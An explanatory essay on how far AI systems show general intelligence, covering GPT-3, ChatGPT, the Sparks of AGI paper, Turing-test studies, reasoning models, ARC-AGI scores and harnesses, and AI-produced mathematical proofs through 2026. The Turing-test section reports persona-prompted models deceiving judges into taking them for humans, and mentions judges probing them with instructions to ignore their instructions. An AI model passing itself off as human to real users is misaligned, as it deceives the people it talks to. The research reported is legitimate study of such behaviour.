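Before GPT-3, a developer who wanted a language model to do a particular job usually trained it further on thousands of examples of that job. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) tested whether GPT-3 could do without this extra training. The researchers put an instruction and usually 10 to 100 worked examples into the prompt, the text that the model continues. For translation, the prompt might contain English sentences with their French versions, followed by an English sentence for the model to translate. The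 model's weights did not change. People call this method few-shot learning, or zero-shot learning if the prompt contains only an instruction.

On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last score matched or beat those of models trained specifically for the test that also couldn't look anything up. On CoQA, which tests questions about a passage, GPT-3 scored 85.0 out of 100 with examples, compared with 55 for its predecessor GPT-2 and over 90 for the best specially trained systems. It did poorly on some other reading tests and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Exploring Transformers in Natural Language Generation* (2021) reports that people could tell GPT-3's short news articles from human ones only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

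Unlike Watson, GPT-3 could at least attempt a new kind of task from a one-sentence instruction. Larger models also made better use of examples in the prompt than smaller ones did.

GPT-3's results called for caution, partly because its training text came largely from the web, which contains the questions and answers of many tests. Brown and colleagues looked for test material in the training text and marked or dropped the results they thought unreliable. They also left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the prompt or only recognised tasks it had met in training. People still disagree about this, and they can't settle it from the scores alone.

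### ChatGPT

GPT-3 was awkward to use because it continued text, even when that wasn't what the user had asked for. Given a question, it might write more questions, as though completing a list. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI dealt with this without changing the design of the network. People wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then compared several of the model's own answers to the same request. OpenAI used their preferences as the reward in reinforcement learning, which made the model more likely to write the kind of answer they preferred.

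OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot trained in a similar way, in November 2022. A million people signed up in five days, and after a year it had 100 million weekly users, according to the Korean report *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026). By December 2026, OpenAI reported more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to the Chinese site DoNews in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

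In *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), OpenAI reports that people use ChatGPT for a wider range of tasks over time, which suggests that it is good at more than one thing. Its popularity alone is not a measure of intelligence, since ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, also had admirers.

### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

In March 2023 OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4. Researchers at Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, had been using an early version for months. Their paper, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", described GPT-4 as an early and still incomplete version of an AGI system.

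Sébastien Bubeck and his colleagues avoided standard tests, and made up tasks that the model was unlikely to have seen. Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes several of them:

- They asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 suggested arranging the eggs in three rows on the book and laying the laptop on top of them.
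- They asked for a proof in rhyme that there are infinitely many prime numbers.
- GPT-4 wrote code that drew a unicorn. The researchers deleted the part that drew the horn and asked the model to put it back, which it did.
- They asked for a letter in which Gandhi recommends an electron to his wife as a candidate for US president.

The unicorn test is better than it sounds because, although GPT-4 might have memorised code for a unicorn, it had to identify the head in the drawing to restore the horn. The tasks also had little in common, and GPT-4 did them all without further training. Bubeck said it could do many, if not most, of the things he had expected to be beyond it.

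The paper's main weakness was its method. The researchers chose the tasks and judged the answers themselves, and striking successes don't show how often the model fails. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University pointed out that the researchers described their approach as subjective and informal in their own introduction, and he considered the paper closer to publicity than to research. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Wired in *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023) that the paper "shows some interesting phenomena" but makes exaggerated claims about them.

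Other researchers could not repeat the tests either, because the Microsoft team had used a version of GPT-4 from before OpenAI trained it to avoid harmful answers. Microsoft said the public version was less powerful. In *The Sparks of AGI?*, Marcus objected that OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's design or training data, so nobody outside the company could check whether a task was new to the model. His objection seems right, and it applies to most of the leading models since.

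Marcus also asked whether a calculator could count as an early and incomplete AGI. This objection is less convincing, because a calculator does one kind of task and the paper's evidence was the variety of tasks GPT-4 could do. The paper showed fairly well that GPT-4 had an unusual range. It contained little about how reliable GPT-4 was within that range, and the researchers themselves reported that the model planned poorly.

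### The Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing had proposed a more systematic way to judge a machine by conversation. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to seem human. The machine passes if judges can't reliably tell which is which.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, carried out this test with 126 students at their university and 158 people recruited online. The judge talked to a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. A system that judges could not distinguish from a person would win half of its games. After 1,023 games, the results were:

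| System | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% |

All of these are language models except ELIZA, which Jones and Bergen included to check that the judges were paying attention. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports an earlier, easier version in which each judge talked to only one partner. Judges in that version took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time. In the 2025 test, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than the actual human.

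The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's rate of passing for human. Without it, the model was told only to pass for human and given some background, such as the rules and recent news. The persona prompt also told it to act like a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, to write very short replies with some slang and no full stops, and not to show much knowledge of the world. Jones and Bergen don't think this counts against the result, since the same model produced the conversation either way, and following such a prompt is itself a skill. They have a point, but the prompt worked partly by hiding what the model knew, so the test was rewarding something other than intelligence.

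The judges' behaviour supports the same conclusion. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had expected, in only 12%. They did best when they typed something strange or told the witness to ignore its instructions, but few tried either. ELIZA's 23% is also a reason for caution, because some judges chose it as the human for being rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect of an AI.

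Jones and Bergen argue that a model can't win by style alone, because in each game it has to seem more human than a real person. But style may be most of what a judge has to go on in five minutes of small talk, and it was the reason judges gave most often. The study shows that a suitably prompted language model can pass for a stranger in a short chat, but not that it could keep this up for a week or deceive an expert with money at stake. Jones and Bergen call the test a measure of humanlikeness rather than a direct test of intelligence.

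### Reasoning models and agents

The models described so far were trained mainly to imitate human writing and to produce answers that human raters preferred. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo to imitate human moves and then improved it by rewarding it for winning. From 2024, companies applied the same idea to language models, rewarding them for correct answers to problems whose answers a computer can check.

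A model does better at a hard problem if it writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering, because each step becomes part of the text it reads next. In training, the model makes several attempts at a problem, such as a sum with a known answer or a program that must pass certain tests. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, and a correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25, so each correct attempt scored 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these differences. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them, so the problems can't be too easy or too hard.

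OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a reasoning model it had trained on such problems without first showing it worked solutions. During training, its score on a mathematics competition for American school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its chains of thought became much longer, although nobody had told it to write more.

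The reward has some of the same limits as the one in Go. It applies only where a computer can check success, which is easy for a sum and hard for legal advice or a cancer treatment. It also usually depends on the final answer, so a model can be rewarded for faulty steps that happen to lead to the correct one.

Developers turn such a model into an agent by connecting it to tools. The model writes a request in an agreed format, for example to search the web or run a program. The software around the model, called a harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. An agent asked to fix a bug might read a file, run the tests, change a line, and repeat this until the tests pass. Developers can reward the whole sequence according to whether the tests passed in the end. The network still produces one token at a time, but some tokens now change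 things outside the conversation. Reasoning models and agents account for most of the later rise in scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles and for the mathematical proofs of 2026.

### Is it only patterns of text?

Many critics think that none of this amounts to understanding. Veres (2022), in *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language*, proposes calling language models "corpus models" because they contain the statistics of a particular collection of text. He points out that they also write good computer code, even though programming languages have exact rules written by their designers, so a network's success with English can't show that human language works without rules. He also expects a network to fail where a system of rules would not. Anyone who knows the rule can infer P from "P and Q" whatever P and Q are, but he argues that a network has learned only the associations in its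 training text.

His argument about code is sound, but it concerns what language models can teach us about people. The prediction about unfamiliar cases matters more here, and there is evidence for and against it.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) supports him. It reports that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. The decoding rule is the same in both cases, so the model was evidently relying in part on what people usually write. Millière (2024) gives another example in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*. One researcher found that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on a test that uses short stories to ask whether someone will act on a false belief. Another made small changes to the stories that left the reasoning the same, and the model failed.

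The best answer to the critics is that a pattern can itself be a general rule. Millière describes mechanisms called induction heads, which researchers found by examining how transformers calculate. Very roughly, if a name such as "Zorbin Quell" appears in a text and "Zorbin" appears again later, an induction head makes "Quell" more likely to follow. This works even for a name that never occurs in the training text, so it can't be a stored association between those two words. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on a stream of small invented languages. The transformer then combined the words of a new language about as well as people did, and made similar mistakes. Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that a network's design doesn't guarantee this kind of ability, but suitable training can produce it.

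Reinforcement learning also complicates the critics' argument, because a model rewarded for correct answers no longer learns only what people are likely to write. Veres wrote before these models existed, and the term "corpus model" describes them less well than it described GPT-3.

Neither reply shows that a model has learned a general rule in any particular case. GPT-4 apparently had part of the rule for the cipher and filled in the rest with likely words. Researchers can find out how much of a model's success comes from general rules only by testing it on problems unlike those in its training data, which is difficult when the company that made it won't say what the data contained.

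## Can a test separate general intelligence from practised skill?

A system may do well on a test because it can work out new problems, or because its builders gave it a lot of practice on similar ones. The score looks the same either way. In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first of the ARC-AGI tests, a set of puzzles meant to distinguish the two. On the third test, the best score rose from under 1% in March 2026 to 100% in November.

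### Buying skill

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argued that developers can give a program skill at almost any task by building in knowledge or adding training data. With a large enough table of video game situations, each paired with a good action, a program could play superbly by looking up the nearest match, but the table would not help it play a different game. Chollet thought the neural networks of the time worked much like this. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

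Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning, and can probably learn much else. But a chess program may owe its skill entirely to its programmers' intelligence. Chollet used this difference to defend critics accused of the AI effect, the tendency to stop calling a task a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. In his view, doing the task was never a sign of intelligence in a machine.

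He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the more intelligent one ends up better at a range of tasks that nobody prepared it for. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, expresses doubt that this efficiency is everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one manifestation of intelligence. The doubt is reasonable, because an elderly judge may learn a card game more slowly than a teenager and still decide a case better.

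### The coloured grids

Each puzzle in Chollet's test shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts. In one public puzzle, the first grid of each pair has green outlines on a black background. In the second, the black cells inside closed outlines have turned yellow, while those inside outlines with a gap stay black. A person who knows the difference between inside and outside can solve it.

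All of Chollet's puzzles rely on ideas that children acquire by about the age of four. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising one solution doesn't help with the next, and official scores come from puzzles that Chollet did not publish. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the original private set scored 97% and 98%.

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024. Language models had improved on most other tests in those years, so ARC-AGI was evidently measuring something different. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that o3 showed an ability to adapt to new tasks "never seen before in the GPT-family models". OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, so the format was not new to it.

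In March 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet runs with Mike Knoop and others, released ARC-AGI-2. It has the same format, but its puzzles take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. Chollet and others reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that o3 solved only about 3% of them. By the end of the year Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%, according to the foundation's annual review, ARC Prize (2025). In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 reached 95.0%.

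### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. There are no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and nobody explains the controls or the aim. A model is told little more than that it is playing a game and should try to win. Players have to experiment, guess the goal and make a plan. Later levels combine what earlier levels introduced.

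The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), also describes how it scores efficiency. If a typical person finishes a level in h actions and the system takes a actions, the system's score for the level is (h / a)². Suppose that people need 10 actions:

- A system that takes 10 scores 100%.
- A system that takes 20 scores 25%.
- A system that takes 50 scores 4%, and the tester stops it there.

Later levels count for more. A system that matches people on the first three levels of a five-level game and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5), or 40%. A system can earn a small bonus for beating people on a level, but its score for a game cannot exceed 100%.

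The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The foundation then studied 160 attempts by two slightly newer models and published its findings as *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The models often noticed what a key did without working out what it was for. They also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris or Frogger. Opus 4.7 won the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. It kept this theory on the second level, where the theory no longer worked, and never recovered.

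### Where the human baseline comes from

*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco. They came for 90-minute sessions, had one try at each game and received about $130, plus $5 for every game they finished. Roughly ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed.

This is the basis for its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games, but that doesn't mean a typical person can solve them all. By the foundation's counts for the 25 public games, people completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of fourteen finished another.

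The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. The foundation originally used the second-best player's count, but switched to the median because one lucky run could distort the result. The change made the baseline easier to beat, though it raised scores by only about half a percentage point at the time.

### One model, two scores

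In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines the test's harness, which controls what the model sees and remembers. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn from a list of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of losing it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

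When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the foundation tested it on 55 unpublished games with two harnesses. The standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it had written. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserved its reasoning and summarised long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs for six settings that control how much the model reasons before acting. Four are shown here, with costs to the nearest thousand dollars.

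| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,000 | 98.6%, $17,000 |
| High | 54.8%, $41,000 | 99.9%, $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,000 | 98.0%, $21,000 |
| None | 35.2%, $50,000 | 96.7%, $23,000 |

Astra scored higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than without the adapter at the maximum reasoning setting. Under the standard harness, it also scored higher with no reasoning than with a little. A plausible explanation is that a model without private reasoning has to reason in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

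The adapter's best run cost about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

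Which of Astra's scores to believe depends on whether the adapter gives the model outside help. Some harnesses clearly give such help. A team at Duke University built one after studying a few of the public games, and it raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejects harnesses that contain knowledge about the test but accepts general settings available to every customer. The adapter is a general setting of this kind. The human testers also remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next, so 99.9% is the better figure for comparing Astra with people. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models with each other, and the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to win with it.

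By November other companies had caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists these scores, among others:

| Model, 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6, September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| Inkling 2 Small, November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
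| Gemini 4 Carbon, November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2, November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

ARC-AGI-3 scores on the foundation's leaderboard may come from either harness. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes figures of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with the adapter and 70.3% without it. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), he gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard harness. The ranking of the leading models therefore also depends on the harness.

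### Fewer moves than people

At the maximum reasoning setting with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, the foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines, and thought that even a model that could finish the games would need much more trial and error. The foundation found that the leading models tend either to miss how a game works or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people.

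Astra kept unusually compact notes. In one game, it used its own shorthand to record the lengths of several mechanisms and the coordinates of the controls, then listed in order the changes it would make. It also combined the effects of single keys into a working description of the game, whereas models in the spring had noticed such effects but failed to combine them.

This seriously weakens a view that Chollet and colleagues put forward in January 2026, that AI reasoning, unlike human reasoning, was tied to what a model already knew. Eight months later, a general-purpose model was learning unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most of the people who finished them. Chollet and colleagues also wrote that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still science fiction, but winning small games doesn't test that claim.

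But efficiency of action is only part of what Chollet meant by efficiency in 2019. The score is based on the number of moves and leaves out the reasoning between them. A person with 20 minutes and $5 at stake has good reason to press keys and see what happens, while a model can write pages of analysis before each move without lowering its score. The score also isn't adjusted for practice a system had before the test. Chollet's definition requires the tester to account for that practice, which nobody outside OpenAI can do for Astra. People also bring years of experience to the games, so it is hard to say what equal preparation would look like.

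### Leaks and practice

Any benchmark can mislead if its answers leak. The foundation keeps its test items private, but to test a commercial model it must send them to the company's servers, and it acknowledges a small risk of leakage. It reserves another set for an annual contest in which the entries run offline. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams in that year's contest passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and that the winner scored 91.25%, up from 24% a year earlier. Leaked answers are therefore unlikely to explain the general rise in scores.

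Practice on similar tasks is harder to rule out. A company can use a model to generate millions of ARC-style puzzles, check the solutions by computer and train on the successful attempts. While testing Google's Gemini 3, the foundation found that the model's reasoning referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. These are the ARC colour codes, and nothing in the test had mentioned them, so the model's training data must have included ARC material. Chollet and colleagues concluded that such practice was helping models on the first two tests, but they could not tell how much, or whether the companies intended it.

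ARC-AGI-3's designers made its private games deliberately different from the public ones so that practice would help less. The Duke harness's failure on an unfamiliar game suggests that this is effective against narrow preparation. But Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, and contest entries are usually built for the test, so developers can evidently still gain a good deal of skill at these games by preparing for them. OpenAI could have trained Astra on thousands of imitation games, though there is no public evidence either way. Even if it did, Astra would have had to apply that practice to games designed to differ from the public ones, which requires a broader ability than the lookup table in Chollet's example.

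### Does the score measure general intelligence?

Even if none of a test's questions have leaked, it may not measure what it is named for. The best evidence in ARC's favour is that scores stayed low while language models grew, then jumped when reasoning models appeared, and that those models went on to do much better at programming and mathematics too.

There is also evidence against it. A network with 7 million parameters, trained only for such puzzles, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. That was nine times the score of GPT-4o, which could hold a conversation, translate and write code. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3, so skill at the puzzles evidently doesn't ensure skill at the games. On a collection of other tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 61, the same as the model it replaced. Either those tests don't measure a major advance, or the advance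 was narrower than the ARC-AGI-3 score suggests.

The foundation had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it kept to this position in September, when OpenAI presented Astra as the start of the AGI era. Its reason is that the games are closed worlds, where the same action in the same situation always has the same effect and every level has a definite goal. Real situations often have neither property. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but said the key question was how robust the ability is, and he expected many failures on open-ended tasks.

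In December 2024 Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. That standard could prove him wrong, which matters because believers in AGI may suspect that the successive ARC-AGI tests are another case of the AI effect, with a new test ready whenever a machine passes the old one. By his standard the gap is closing quickly. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, ARC-AGI-2 a little over one, and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months. The foundation is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves. Most people would find those hard too, so a machine's failure at them would not show that there are still tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI.

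## How do AI's mathematical proofs compare with its performance at ordinary work?

An unsolved mathematical problem is a good test in one respect, because a model can't have memorised a published answer. In 2026 AI models solved several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, producing the important new theorem that Simon had predicted for 1967. But in November 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that it had given six recent models some of its staff's work, and that none did a single task to the standard it expects of an employee.

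### From school competitions to open problems

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 points on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, which was just enough for a gold medal. Each solved five of the six problems within the contestants' time limit and wrote its proofs in ordinary English. DeepMind's systems had reached silver the year before, but people first had to translate the problems into a formal language. Olympiad problems do have known solutions, however, and a gifted teenager can find one in an hour or two.

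The first big claim that AI had solved research problems embarrassed OpenAI. Mentat's *The redemption proof* recounts that in October 2025 the company claimed its model had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main archive of those problems, pointed out that the model had only found solutions already in print. Seven months later Bloom put his name to a paper confirming that another OpenAI model had found a real counterexample to a question Erdős asked in 1946. The same month, George Tsoukalas and colleagues described a system that had solved nine more of Erdős's problems, according to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026).

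In August Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, which governs how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed but, in the process, improved a longstanding lower bound on the share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis. An AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis followed in November.

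In September OpenAI's internal model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, sometimes "blow up". This means that the calculated speed of the fluid becomes infinite at some point, which can't happen in a real fluid. Scientific American reports that OpenAI had a computer check the proof, which leaves almost no doubt that it is correct. The remaining argument is about credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were using a particular method on a related one. OpenAI denies this.

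On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two calculations on a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For the grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a larger grid, both use products that take one number from each row and each column. The permanent adds all of these products, while the determinant subtracts half of them. A 20-by-20 grid has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products, but the minus signs allow a shortcut for computing the determinant without listing them all. The proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

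The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". The result also shows how fast the models were improving. In August an OpenAI model had proved only that computing the permanent of an n-by-n grid without division takes at least a little more than n² operations, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

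On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude on the invariant subspace problem. If you rotate a ball, the points on its axis stay on the axis. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every well-behaved linear operation on a standard kind of infinite-dimensional space must likewise keep some smaller part of the space within itself. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, explains that Claude constructed an operation that does not.

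### How fast can anyone multiply matrices?

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two of them is one of the most common calculations in computing. It makes up most of the computation in neural networks. Each entry of the answer combines a row of the first matrix with a column of the second. This method takes eight multiplications for two 2-by-2 matrices and n³ for two n-by-n matrices, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight.

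You can sometimes save a multiplication by doing more additions. Calculating ac, bd and ad + bc directly takes four multiplications, but you can use three by calculating ac, bd and (a + b)(c + d), then subtracting the first two products from the third to get ad + bc. With a = 2, b = 3, c = 4 and d = 5, the three products are 8, 15 and 45, and 45 − 8 − 15 = 22, which equals 2 × 5 + 3 × 4.

In 1969 Volker Strassen found a trick of this kind that multiplies two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications. It is most useful for big matrices. A computer can cut a big matrix into four blocks, treat the blocks like numbers, and use the trick again inside each block. Doubling n then means seven times as much work instead of eight, so the total grows as n to the power 2.81. For more than fifty years, later researchers found better tricks that lowered this exponent by smaller and smaller amounts.

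| Method | Exponent | Increase in work when n doubles |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 8 times |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7 times |
| Best before 2026 | 2.37 | 5.2 times |
| OpenAI, 2026 | 2.25 | 4.8 times |
| What many researchers expected to be possible | 2 | 4 times |

No method can have an exponent below 2, because the answer has n² entries and the computer must at least write them down. Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) how OpenAI determined the lowest possible exponent. In October it published a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, a result that outside researchers have since proved independently. In November it published a proof that no possible method can do better. The second result is more surprising because it contradicts what many specialists believed. Neither result will necessarily make computers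 faster, because the exponent describes only very large matrices, and methods with low exponents often need impractically many steps on matrices of ordinary size.

### What a proof checker checks

A language model can write a long proof with an error that few readers would notice, so companies have their models rewrite proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

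To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone first has to define "even", for example by saying that n is even if there is a whole number k with n = k + k. The proof starts from m = a + a and n = b + b, and gives a + b as the number that shows m + n is even. Lean must then confirm that (a + a) + (b + b) equals (a + b) + (a + b). It accepts this only on the basis of theorems about addition that it has already checked, which go back to a few axioms. A small program called the kernel does the final checking, which a persuasive style cannot affect.

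In Lean, an author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof step. Quartz (2026) reports that Lean versions of ten proofs OpenAI released in August contained no "sorry", so Lean's kernel had checked every step.

The kernel doesn't check whether the definitions mean what people think they mean. If someone had defined "even" so that every number qualified, Lean would still accept the proof, but the theorem would be worthless, so somebody has to read the statement of the theorem. According to Vozpopuli, a tool called Comparator makes this easier by checking that the proved statement matches a simplified one that people have reviewed and that the proof relies on no extra axioms. A reader can then concentrate on that short statement and let the computer check the proof.

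Translation into Lean used to be very slow. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a project, funded for five years, to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Claude Fable 5.2 translated the proof in 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

An AI's proof can let people know that a theorem is true without knowing why. OpenAI's model also produced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei. On 12 November, Linford (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists chosen by OpenAI had affirmed the Lean version, but the 1,147-page written proof remained unreleased.

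### How many problems did the models fail to solve?

*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI's August announcement of its ten proofs, put the cost of the tokens needed to find them at roughly $2,000. Willison observed that OpenAI hadn't mentioned how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them. Some other projects did report that number.

| Project | Problems tried | Outcome |
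|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 67 | 23 small improvements, 36 ties with the best known result, 8 worse |
| First Proof, February 2026 | 10 | At least 5 probably solved |
| OpenAI's manuscripts, October 2026 | About 4,000 | 372 solved or advanced |

AlphaEvolve is a DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and a computer keeps those that score best. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician who used it, told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have found any one of its results in a few months (*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026).

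First Proof was a set of unpublished problems that eleven leading mathematicians took from their own research and gave AI systems a week to solve. OpenAI first thought its model had solved six and then withdrew one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without experts.

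The largest count of AI proofs comes from 6 October, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each. It made progress on 372 of them, or about one in eleven, but the rate of complete solutions was lower because the 372 include partial progress. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

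A success rate of one in eleven would be terrible for an accountant, but on open research problems no human mathematician could approach it across so many subjects. A low rate also matters less in mathematics than elsewhere, because earlier failures don't affect whether a proof is correct. Still, a person who gives the model a particular open problem should usually expect no solution.

### The medallists' objection

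By September many mathematicians were angry. Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal signed a declaration, which he published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Howlett, in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, connects the declaration to the solution of one of the field's biggest open problems a week earlier.

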